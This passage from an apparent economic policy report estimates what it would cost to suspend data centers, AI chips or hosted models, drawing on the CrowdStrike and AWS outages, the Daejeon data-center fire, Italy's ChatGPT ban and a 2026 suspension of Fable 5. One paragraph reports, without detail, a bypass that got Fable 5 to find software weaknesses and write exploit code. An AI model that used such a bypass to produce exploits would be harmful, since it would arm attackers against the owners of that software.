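The same central bank also gave banks short-term permission to use foreign data centers, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), although Gulf countries usually require banks to keep customer data inside the country. A government planning for a suspension could draft such permissions in advance, but they would help only banks that already had a copy of their data abroad or could make one before the machines stopped.

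Financial regulators have worried for years about dependence on a few cloud companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets European supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical. They consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do to financial services, how many important institutions rely on it, and how easily those institutions could switch. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Equinix, which runs colocation centers. In Britain the Treasury can designate "critical third parties", and regulators can then set resilience rules for them.

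Both regimes mainly address the failure of one supplier. A bank's exit plan for AWS may be to move to Microsoft, but a full suspension would close Microsoft's data centers too. DORA still helps because it requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and make it available to supervisors. For this sector, European officials therefore have much of the customer list that governments otherwise lack. They could use it to estimate the damage from closing a particular provider before ordering the closure.

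### Patient records, laboratories and scans

Hospital doctors use a computer system to look up a patient's history, allergies and current drugs, order blood tests and scans, and read the results. Prescriptions also go to the pharmacy electronically. Some hospitals run this software on their own premises, while others rent it hosted remotely, often from the company that wrote it. A full suspension would cut off the hospitals that rent. Hospitals that run the software themselves would still have working records, but might lose an outside laboratory or the link to pharmacies.

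The best measurements of a widespread hospital failure come from 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software. Windows computers that installed it crashed, and technicians had to repair each machine by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the effects from outside in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, using a system they had built to detect ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Every three hours they probed the internet addresses of American hospitals that use Epic, a common patient-record system, and counted how many responded. They flagged a hospital when the count moved at least two standard deviations from its level over the previous two weeks. They also tested the connections through which Epic systems exchange patient data with other software.

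Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption. Tully and colleagues then tried to identify the purpose of 1,098 failed services by visiting their web addresses or reading their code. They classed 239 (22%) as patient-facing, including portals where staff read records, systems for viewing scans, and fetal monitors. Another 169 supported operations, such as staff rotas, and 58 supported research. The remaining 57% were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Most disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days.

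These numbers show roughly how widely the outage spread, but they are a poor measure of how severe it was. An address that stopped responding does not prove that doctors had lost their records, since the hospital may have had another way to reach them, and nobody asked the clinicians. The method also does not reliably detect services hosted in the cloud, which are the ones a suspension would stop. CrowdStrike's update disabled computers on the ward as well as servers, while a suspension would leave the ward's computers working but with nothing to connect to. Technicians could not shorten a suspension by repairing machines one by one, as they did after the CrowdStrike update.

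The American Hospital Association (2024) reported on the day of the failure that some hospitals had delayed, diverted or cancelled procedures, while others saw little or no effect. Some hospitals were also affected indirectly because local emergency call centers had gone down.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix sells insurance against cloud failures and published the figure five days after the outage, so it comes from a model rather than from companies' accounts. Health companies lost $1.94 billion and banks $1.15 billion. Together the two sectors bore 57% of the loss but earned only 20% of the revenue, while 130 manufacturers lost a total of only $36 million. The Fortune 500 excludes most public and nonprofit hospitals, so the total loss in health care must be higher.

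Hospitals have "downtime procedures" for computer outages. Staff write notes and drug orders on paper, telephone the laboratory for results, and work from printouts or a saved copy of the records if the hospital made one in time. This works tolerably for some hours. Then the printouts go out of date, new patients arrive whose history nobody can see, and the hospital starts canceling planned operations and sending ambulances elsewhere. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals often prepare poorly for these procedures and that researchers have linked them to a higher likelihood of medical error.

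Hospitals have carried on in this way for weeks after cyberattacks. When a successful attack forces a hospital onto downtime procedures, the hospital stays on them for more than 24 days on average, at an average cost of $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports that the 2017 WannaCry attack led British hospitals to cancel almost 20,000 appointments and cost £92 million over four days. After an attack, hospitals spend part of the time cleaning infected machines, which a suspension would not require.

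A hospital can divert ambulances only if a nearby hospital has working systems, and the extra patients strain that hospital. Tully and colleagues cite research by Dameff and colleagues (2023) that associated a ransomware attack with disruption at adjacent emergency departments. In a full suspension, the nearby hospital may well have lost its records too, because it also kept them on rented servers. The few hospitals with their own servers would receive the other hospitals' emergencies.

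There is little evidence on deaths from outages. Pham and colleagues (2024) found an association between a ransomware attack and the incidence and outcomes of cardiac arrest at untargeted hospitals nearby. An association from one attack is not enough to estimate the death rate from outages in general. Tully and colleagues say that generalizable data on patient outcomes during such outages are lacking.

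The small number of deaths at each hospital explains part of the gap. Suppose 3 in 100 admitted patients normally die in hospital and an outage raises that to 4 in 100. In a hospital with 300 patients, the expected number of deaths would rise from nine to twelve. Chance alone moves a count of nine by about three in either direction, so a single hospital could not distinguish the outage's effect from chance. With 100 patients at each of 759 hospitals, expected deaths would rise from about 2,280 to about 3,040, and chance would account for fewer than 50 of the 760 extra deaths. Researchers could therefore detect an effect of that size in a national outage if they linked records of which systems failed to records of which patients died. The CrowdStrike outage may have been too short to produce such an effect, since most hospitals recovered the same day.

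A finance ministry still needs an estimate for deaths, because leaving them out sets their cost at zero. Suppose hospitals in the invented country with a GDP of $1 trillion admit 80,000 people during the fourteen-day order, half of them to hospitals that lose their records. If losing the records raises a patient's risk of death by one in a thousand, 40 more people die, and if it raises the risk by one in a hundred, 400 more die. American agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million or more when they weigh regulations, so the deaths would cost at least $0.4 billion to $4 billion, compared with $7.25 billion in lost output. No study supports a particular point in that range. At the upper end, these deaths account for more than a third of the order's total cost, and a government could avoid much of that by exempting hospital servers.

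### Government offices

On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service, a South Korean state data center in Daejeon, while workers were moving the batteries that kept its servers powered. The Korea Times (2025) reported that 647 systems went offline, of which 436 served the public and 211 were internal. The fire damaged 96 of them. Staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. That shutdown is probably the closest recorded case to an ordered suspension of government computing, although the systems were in a fire-damaged building.

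The failure at the government data center immediately took down Government24, the main public-service portal, and some of the mobile identity checks that people used for internet banking, as Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (2025) reported. It also affected customs, the police and the fire service, and stopped Korea Post's mail and financial services.

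Other failures were harder to foresee. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* mentions the website families use to reserve cremations, the state's online procurement system, and a system for controlling exports of strategic goods. Officials lost their email and used private messaging apps. Families cannot postpone a funeral for a month, so the cremation site was important even though it would rank near the bottom of these systems by budget or number of users.

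Staff did the work of some of the lost systems by hand. *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Justice, reports that travelers could not enter the address where they would stay, so immigration officers checked it and typed it in at the counter until the address service returned on 29 September. This manual procedure works because the task is short, the staff are already there, and the number of counters limits the volume.

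The national disease-reporting system was down for a month. The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency took reports of the most dangerous diseases by telephone from the first hours. Within a day it had built online forms for the more common ones. Local health centers filled these in from reports that doctors faxed or phoned to them. When the system returned on 28 October, the agency compared the two sets of records. The forms had captured 3,913 cases, against 4,098 in the official data, or about 95%. Cases that laboratories confirmed later probably explain some of the gap.

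When South Korea lost a state data center, the commercial ones stayed on, so officials could still use online forms and messaging apps that ran on commercial services. A full suspension would shut down the commercial centers, and officials would lose those fallbacks, along with any servers they might otherwise have rented. Telephones might still work, as might fax machines in offices that have kept them.

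How much a government would lose depends on how much of its computing it rents. The United States began moving federal systems from agencies' own servers to commercial clouds in 2011, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report on protecting data centers by the think tank American Security Project. A full suspension could be considerably worse for American agencies than the Daejeon fire, unless the order exempted them. In a country that keeps its records in state buildings, tax offices and benefit payments might run almost normally, but banks could not credit the payments to recipients' accounts.

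### Why the outage outlasts the order

Services return some time after they are allowed to restart, and the AWS failure shows why. The cost estimates so far leave out this delay because they cover only a one-day outage for a one-day order.

DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use, had an automatic system to update its list of internet addresses. One copy of that system fell behind and overwrote a new list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as obsolete, leaving the database with no addresses. Engineers restored them by 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. Customers had problems for almost twelve more hours.

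Most of the delay came from restarting. AWS's control software holds a lease on each physical server and cannot start a new customer machine on a server whose lease has lapsed. The leases lapsed while the database was unreachable. Once the database was back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that requests timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming work, restarted selected parts of the system, and had the leases in place by 5:28 a.m. By then a backlog of network settings had formed, so new machines started without a working connection. Automatic health checks then treated working equipment as failed and took it out of service.

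Machines that customers had started before the fault in Virginia kept running. A full suspension would switch those off too, and operators would then have to restart all of them, in every region of the country. Starting machines was the function that took longest to recover after the fault. Operators would at least know about the restart in advance and could do it in stages.

South Korea's recovery was slower still. A week after the fire, officials had restored only 110 of the 647 systems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*, so at least 441 of the 551 undamaged systems that staff had switched off as a precaution were still off. Much of the delay was due to the fire, since workers had to clean soot from the equipment and repair the cooling before they could turn anything on. A suspension without a fire should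 end faster. But the systems also depended on one another, so an undamaged system could be useless until a damaged one returned.

Officials had graded the systems from one to four by importance. After 21 days they had restored 77.5% of the top-grade systems and 40.9% of the lowest-grade ones, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. They had restored all the top-grade systems by mid-November, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed*. The last three systems came back on 29 December, 94 days after the fire. Lee (2025) reported in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* that on the third day the government had expected to need up to a month for the 96 damaged systems.

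The government did not know at first how many systems it had lost. It corrected the number from 647 to 709 on 9 October, thirteen days after the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. It was counting its own systems in its own building. Officials trying to separate AI chips from ordinary servers in private colocation centers, within hours and using other companies' records, would have a much harder task.

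Few of the Daejeon systems had a duplicate at another site. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* cites figures from the office of Yoon Kunyoung, a Democratic Party lawmaker, that put disaster-recovery coverage at 4.3% of servers, with none for the 96 destroyed systems. After the fire, the National Assembly approved 343.4 billion won to improve disaster recovery and gradually move out of the aging center.

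The fire destroyed G-Drive, which stored work files for 125,000 users. Its 858 terabytes of data were lost permanently because nobody had made a backup. The Ministry of Personnel Management had reportedly kept all its work there. Officials believed that final reports survived in a separate approval system and that the lost files were mainly drafts and working papers.

Customers in the Gulf also lost data, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). AWS began advising customers in Bahrain to move after the first zone failed in March, and most had done so before a second zone failed in April and the whole region became unavailable. *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that by September AWS had tried every option for recovering the data left there, and could not restore data held only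 in one of the three UAE zones. This outage has lasted more than six months, far longer than the one in Virginia.

An orderly suspension should destroy little data, because it would leave the disks intact. However, Bahrain's customers had several weeks' warning and other regions to move to, and a suspension would provide neither. If the order took effect within hours, every firm without a copy elsewhere would lose access to its data.

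In the invented country, a two-day restart makes a one-day order closer to a three-day outage. Even if losses stay at the first day's rates, the total rises from $0.21 billion to more than $0.6 billion. The restart adds proportionally much less to the losses from a two-week order.

### Dependence on hosted models

The failures described so far would all result from ordinary servers stopping. There is much less evidence on how much banks, hospitals and agencies depend on hosted AI models.

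The most detailed counts of government AI use are for the United States. The American Security Project reports more than 440 "high-impact" uses in the public sector, where AI output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. More than half of agencies are adopting AI agents, which take actions without a person directing each step, and about 60% of operators of critical infrastructure have adopted AI in some form. The organization argues for more spending on data centers, so it has reason to stress dependence on AI. Its counts also do not separate large hosted models from smaller programs on an agency's own servers, or show whether staff could still make the decisions by hand.

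The available figures for banks measure spending. The National (2026) reported in August that National Bank of Fujairah, a mid-sized UAE bank, was committing 100 million dirhams (about $27 million) a year to becoming "digital-first". The country's largest banks had not disclosed what share of their spending went to digitalization. ADCB now advertises a mobile app with AI features. None of this shows what would happen if the model behind an app became unavailable, though a well-designed app would lose only its assistant and still show the customer's balance.

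Hospitals are less well documented than banks or government offices. American Security Project lists health care among the sectors where agents manage complex tasks, but does not say how many hospitals use them or for what. The table's first two rows are therefore based on judgement about how these tools work, and the last row is based on the outages described above.

| Order | Banks | Hospitals | Government offices |
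|---|---|---|---|
| Model suspension | Chat assistants and drafting tools fail; payments continue | Note-taking and drafting tools fail; records and laboratories continue | Staff draft and sort cases by hand; decisions slow down |
| AI-chip suspension | No rival model to switch to; some fraud and risk checks may fail | Some software that reads scans may fail; doctors read them unaided | High-impact uses that need AI chips stop; portals and records continue |
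| Full suspension | Apps and call centers fail, with many card payments and transfers; ledgers on banks' own computers survive | Rented record, laboratory, imaging and prescription systems fail; staff use paper | Services on commercial clouds fail; the state's own data centers continue |

Most of the harm is in the bottom row. The upper rows look mild because people can still do the models' work, but that will change if employers stop keeping those people. A bank that has replaced its call center staff with a hosted model will have no staff to put back on the phones when a minister suspends the model.

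## Firms that depend on hosted AI models

Losing a hosted model does serious harm to a company that sells a service the model performs, but little to one whose staff only use it to draft emails. Adoption surveys usually count both companies as users. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Most companies, then, probably still use models to help people with their work, not to do work that would stop without them.

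An estimate should treat the two kinds of use separately:

cost per day = (output of people who use models as an aid × fraction they lose without them) + output of products and processes that stop

If hosted AI models became unavailable, a programmer who uses one to find bugs could still look for them herself. A transcription service that sends every recording to a hosted model would have nothing to sell, and an insurer whose AI agent settles claims without staff would stop settling them. Researchers have measured only the losses of workers who use models as aids, by studying government bans and outages.

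### Programmers without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later. Programmers elsewhere in Europe kept their access, so economists could compare them with Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site that records the time of every change. They measured how much activity changed in Italy and subtracted the change in the other countries.

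In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported results within three weeks, using data from over 8,000 users. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a new version of a program on a given day fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. However, users made releases on only about 2.4% of days, and three broader measures of activity did not change significantly.

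Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared more than 36,000 users' work in the four working days before the ban and the four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output, although Italians closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests for changes). Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, perhaps because ChatGPT's wrong answers had wasted more of their time than its right ones saved. An official who relied on the 2023 paper might have entered a 50% loss in the formula, although the same economists later found no significant loss.

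In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues studied the same ban over four months, using data on 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. They measured output by counting new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, and found that losing ChatGPT lowered it by 6.4%. Italians also took up new programming languages 8.4% less often. Less experienced programmers lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found.

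Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to time, since programmers take weeks to design, write and test software and four days may be too short for a loss to appear. If that is right, the harm from losing an AI tool is small at first and grows over the following weeks. The 6.4% figure better suits an order lasting two weeks or more, but it comes from public projects, many run by volunteers, and may not hold for paid work.

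The ban also left programmers with alternatives. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard all stayed available. Italians could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and Google searches for such services jumped after the ban. Bonabi and colleagues tested for both workarounds and concluded that neither had much effect on their results. A virtual private network would not restore access if a suspension switched off the machines running the model.

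*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared Italian and foreign financial analysts who covered the same company and found that the Italians issued relatively fewer earnings forecasts during Italy's ban on ChatGPT.

### Trading during outages

ChatGPT also has accidental outages, and researchers can measure their effect on trading because stock exchanges record it minute by minute. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume fell during outages, especially in companies that had just released news. Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* reports that the fall was about 6% on the New York Stock Exchange across eight major outages between February and August 2023. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes similar evidence on small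 investors, whose trades began to follow AI-generated sentiment soon after ChatGPT's release and stopped following it during outages.

These studies are good evidence that investors were using the model, but they don't measure lost output, since investors can often postpone trades.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, comes closer to separating work that AI only aids from processes that stop without it. Wu built a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers between January 2025 and October 2026, and compared it with automated trading on Ethereum, a public ledger for digital money. Traders there write a program, release it onto the ledger and leave a bot to trade with it. The ledger records both the release and the trades, so Wu could see whether an outage stopped people from building software, stopped the software from running, or both.

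On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of normal. It was 82% of normal the next day, 66% on the third day and 123% on the fourth. The shortfall over the first three days totaled 85% of one normal day's releases, and the fourth day was 23% above normal. About a quarter of the lost work was therefore made up within four days, although the margin of error is wide enough that there may have been no rebound.

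Across all the outages in the registry, trading bots made the most common kind of automated trade at 99% of its normal rate. These bots compete in milliseconds and a hosted model takes several seconds to answer, so traders use models to write the bots' software but not to run it. An insurer can wait several seconds and can therefore use a model within its claims process, so the result for live trading probably doesn't apply to most firms.

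The ledger does not record who uses AI tools, so Wu infers it from the same operators' non-trading programs, whose releases barely changed during outages. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral, which bots also carry out, were well below normal during outages, but Wu could not establish whether the outages were the cause.

### Why the older figures are probably too low

In spring 2023, ChatGPT answered questions in a chat window and programmers copied the parts they wanted. Copilot could only complete blocks of code. An agent can now work on a whole task for several hours, writing, testing and correcting the code. A programmer who supervises several agents loses much more when they stop than one who occasionally asked a chatbot a question, so 6.4% is probably a lower limit for programming today.

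The one-third fall that Wu found covers the period in which agents became common, but it isn't a direct replacement for the older figure because it is a fall in the number of accounts releasing finished programs. One missed test can delay a release until the next day, even if the programmer works normally for the rest of the afternoon. Wu also found no significant difference between the falls in 2025 and 2026, but the margin of error is wide enough that the fall could have grown or shrunk considerably.

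Agents also change which part of the formula applies. Losing a model that only assists staff reduces output by a few percent, but when a firm has handed a whole process to an agent and moved the staff to other work, losing the agent stops the process altogether. Neither the Italian studies nor the trading studies measure that loss, which will probably come to make up most of the cost of a suspension.

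### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received the export-control order that led it to suspend both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that a narrow flaw should not be cause for recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

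Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass that Amazon's researchers found as a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic says it tested weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could do the same. This is a company's account of an order against its own product, but if it is accurate, the order removed almost no danger. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and most customers regained Fable 5 the next day, after 18 or 19 days without it.

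Anthropic's other models kept running throughout, so customers had an obvious replacement. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to various models, told them so in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, but said it did not know if or when Fable 5 would return. That uncertainty raises the cost of an order, because a customer who expects to wait 18 days can postpone some work, but one with no date has to pay for a switch that may prove unnecessary. Anthropic also asked Amazon Web Services to withdraw both models in every region, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*.

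Switching was harder for firms that had built the model into their own software. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and code systems that called either model, and to consider disabling or rerouting them. It warned especially about software that automatically adopts the newest model. A firm using such software could have become dependent on Fable 5 within three days without anyone deciding to use it.

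Anthropic apologized for the disruption but gave no figure for customers' losses. These losses were probably small for most customers, who had used Fable 5 for only three days and could return to their previous model. Suspending a model that firms had relied on for a year would cost them more, but the Fable 5 case does not show how much more.

The restored model was also slightly less useful. Anthropic had trained a new filter to satisfy the government. The company says this filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 for the first week, and customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer for access. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) therefore told businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

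### What developers earn in a day

AI developers' sales are easier to find than the losses their customers would suffer in a suspension. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Such rates are usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. The two companies' combined rate is about $135 billion a year worldwide, or $370 million a day, roughly 0.1% of world output.

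That is roughly the most the two companies could lose in daily sales if all their models stopped everywhere. They would lose less in a short suspension, because many customers pay for a month or a year in advance.

Customers' losses could be several times the fees they pay, or much smaller than those fees. Suppose a law firm pays $100 a day for a model that saves its staff $400 worth of time. If the firm loses access and stops paying, it is $300 a day worse off. If it can switch to a rival that saves $350 worth of time for the same fee, it loses only $50 a day. But suppose the firm also uses the model to run a document-checking service that brings in $5,000 a day from clients. If it finds no replacement, it loses about fifty times the fee.

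Revenue is still useful as a check. The invented country, with a GDP of $1 trillion, produces about 0.9% of world output, so its proportional share of the $370 million would be about $3.3 million a day. Rich countries buy more AI than poor ones, so the actual figure may be closer to $10 million. If an estimate of the country's losses is hundreds of times higher than that, its assumptions need rechecking.

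### Finding a substitute

An employee who loses access to one chatbot can open another within minutes, but a product built on a hosted model takes longer to switch. Programmers write and test its instructions for one particular model, and another may return answers in a form that the rest of the software can't read. Darren Guccione, who runs the software company Keeper Security, said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that large firms can afford to invest in a range of models, while smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few.

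Firms have some experience of losing one AI provider. In Wu's registry, disruptions that affected programmers total 887 hours at OpenAI and 838 hours at Anthropic over 22 months, or a little over 5% of the time at each. Most firms that rely heavily on either company have probably had a reason to arrange a fallback. But if the two companies' disruptions were unrelated, they would overlap only about 0.3% of the time. Shared cloud suppliers probably raise that figure a little, but few firms can have much experience of losing both providers for long.

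The rival also needs enough spare AI chips to serve the new customers. Developers gave no cause in most of their outage reports, but Wu attributes 19% of the outages they did explain to overload. If a government suspended all the models of one of the largest developers, that developer's customers could well overload its rivals within hours.

Cheng told Lee that fear of a market shutdown caused by the failure of one AI tool is "unwarranted because competing tools are available". That is reasonable for an accident at one company or for a model suspension, but an AI-chip suspension would leave firms with only the large models that run abroad. A small country acting alone might lose little, because data centers abroad could absorb its demand and might already serve much of it. The United States could not rely on this, because the rest of the world would struggle to replace the capacity of its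 AI chips. If many countries suspended their chips together, firms would have few foreign data centers left to use.

Some firms could fall back on models that run on their own machines. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that a kill switch would be hard to implement because AI also runs on phones, laptops and office networks. Such local models would make an AI-chip suspension less costly, at least for simple jobs such as summarizing a document. But they are usually weaker than the large hosted models, and a firm has to install and test them beforehand. A firm that runs a powerful model on its own large cluster of AI chips would also have to shut it down.

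The remaining fallback is to have people do the work. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant failed, they kept working at their faster pace, apparently because they had learned its methods. This is encouraging for firms that use AI to assist workers, but it helps only those that still employ workers with this experience.

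### Estimates for the two narrower orders

Suppose that in the invented country, people who use hosted models as an aid produce 20% of output, and that their output falls by 6% without the models. The loss is $33 million a day. Suppose that another 1% of output comes from products and processes that stop altogether, which adds $27 million. If nobody can find a substitute, the total is about $60 million a day.

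An AI-chip suspension comes close to that case if data centers abroad have no spare capacity. For a model suspension, suppose the named models account for 40% of use. People who use them as an aid lose the full benefit on the first day and a tenth of it on each day after that, because a rival's model is nearly as good. Firms with products or processes built on the named models take four days to move them to another model.

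| Loss over fourteen days | Model suspension | AI-chip suspension |
|---|---|---|
| People who use a model as an aid | $30 million | $460 million |
| Products and processes that stop | $44 million | $384 million |
| Total | $74 million | $844 million |

The AI-chip suspension costs about eleven times as much as the model suspension, although it affects only two and a half times as much use. The rest of the difference comes from the loss of substitutes. If no customers switched developers, the model suspension would cost $338 million instead of $74 million. A government considering a model suspension should therefore check whether other developers can take on the affected customers, and perhaps ask them to reserve capacity before it announces the order.

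If firms later make up a tenth of the loss from the AI-chip suspension, as the earlier example assumed for a two-week suspension, the net loss is about $0.76 billion. The cruder method, which assumed that 3% of output depended on AI chips, gave $0.72 billion. Both results depend on guesses, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring. The revenue check suggests that they may be too high. A loss of $60 million a day is six times what the country might plausibly pay OpenAI and Anthropic, so every dollar spent on their models would have to support six dollars of output.

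The estimate depends most on the share of output that stops. If the loss among AI-aided workers were 12% instead of 6%, a two-week suspension would cost about $1.3 billion. If products and processes that can't run without a model made up 5% of output instead of 1%, the suspension would cost about $2.4 billion. The Census and McKinsey figures don't measure the share of output that would stop, but a statistical office could find it fairly cheaply by asking firms which of their services would fail on the first day without a hosted model.

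### Agents that stop in the middle of a task

These figures assume that firms can stop work without leaving tasks half done. An agent that loses its model partway through a job may have charged a customer without placing the order, or changed only half the entries in a database. Someone then has to find and fix the errors, which could take longer than the outage itself, particularly if the agent kept poor records.

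Few firms seem to have rehearsed shutting down their AI systems. ITPro reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because Kiteworks sells data-security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject, and the respondents may not represent businesses in general.

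The survey also asked about firms' ability to stop their own agents, which is different from being able to carry on without them. A firm could have a working off switch but no staff to take over the work. Testing the switch would still show the firm which tasks its agents leave unfinished, so that, given even an hour's notice of a suspension order, it could complete or reverse them.

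## Investment, share prices and the power grid

A suspension also costs people who never use a data center, such as the builders working on new ones, the investors who lent money for them and the companies that supply their electricity. Most of these losses are small if the computers restart within a day or two. They grow the longer the suspension lasts, and faster if investors come to expect another.

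### How much growth comes from AI building

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). Without that investment, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%, according to GlobeSt's *Data center boom powers most of US economic growth this year* (2025). A small category can account for nearly all growth if it expands quickly while the rest of the economy barely grows.

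These figures overstate what the economy would lose without AI. Furman pointed out that interest rates and electricity prices would probably be lower without the boom, so other sectors would grow more. He estimated very roughly that this could make up half of the lost growth.

Imports reduce the figure further because they do not count toward GDP. If an American firm spends $100 on servers that contain $60 of imported chips, GDP rises by only $40, but a calculation based on investment alone counts the full $100. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) notes that chip production is concentrated in East Asia, where the AI boom has raised growth through exports.

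In a sudden suspension, only a drop in imports would offset much of the lost investment. A canceled server order reduces imports as soon as it reduces investment, so much of the loss falls on Taiwan or South Korea. Shutting off AI chips for two weeks would not lower interest rates or lead other firms to start building factories.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Zacks, an investment research firm, cites a later comment by Furman about an AI technology sector that makes up 8% of the US economy and is growing by 14%. Multiplying the two gives about 1.1 percentage points of growth. The Conference Board, a business research group, expected the whole economy to grow by about 1.5% at the time. The comment is second-hand and Zacks does not define the sector, so it suggests only that AI was still a large source of growth.

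### Banning construction and halting operations

New York stopped new data center construction in July 2026 and Texas followed in August, as public opposition grew. The economist Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, responded with *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*. He argued that a ban in a few states would matter little because construction would move elsewhere, but that a ban by nearly every state or the federal government would cut off the main source of American growth, put many people out of work and damage their retirement savings.

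Smith nevertheless favors limits in the long run. If computing stays scarce, its owners will reserve it for the most valuable tasks and leave other work to people. Limits would also keep AI companies from bidding up the price of energy until households can't afford it.

The ban he describes applies only to new data centers. Existing ones keep running, so card payments still clear and customers can still use hosted models. Construction workers and equipment makers bear the first losses, followed by firms that need computing capacity that hasn't been built. A temporary suspension, by contrast, stops services on the first day but lets builders carry on working.

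Suppose the invented country invests 2% of its GDP, or $20 billion a year, in data centers, and half of that pays for imports. A construction ban would then reduce domestic output by up to $10 billion a year, before counting any investment that replaced it. If construction stopped only for a fourteen-day suspension, the domestic loss would be about $0.4 billion, and builders would make up most of it later when they finished the buildings.

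If the order frightened investors into building a quarter less for a year, the country would lose another $2.5 billion of output, about a third as much as the $7.25 billion that the fourteen-day full suspension costs in lost services. Smith's warning therefore applies to a short suspension only if the suspension persuades investors to stop building.

### From lost revenue to lenders

An AI developer usually rents much of its computing. The data center may belong to a company set up solely to own that project and borrow against it. The owner uses the developer's rent to repay its lenders. If a suspension stops the developer's sales, the rent is still due unless the contract excuses it. If the developer can't pay, a larger technology company that guaranteed the lease may have to. The Bank of England says the risk to lenders depends on the quality of these leases and guarantees.

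Companies had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023, according to the US Federal Reserve's November stability report (reported in Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). This borrowing made up nearly a third of the debt issued by financially strong companies outside the financial sector. The Bank of England's comparable figure is about 8%, but it covers only bonds from the "hyperscalers", the few technology giants that run the largest data centers (Dow Jones, 2026, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*).

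Much of the exposure does not appear as debt at all. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) gives the Federal Reserve's figures for seven large technology companies in the second quarter of 2026:

- less than $1 trillion of debt on their balance sheets;
- more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments;
- nearly $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started.

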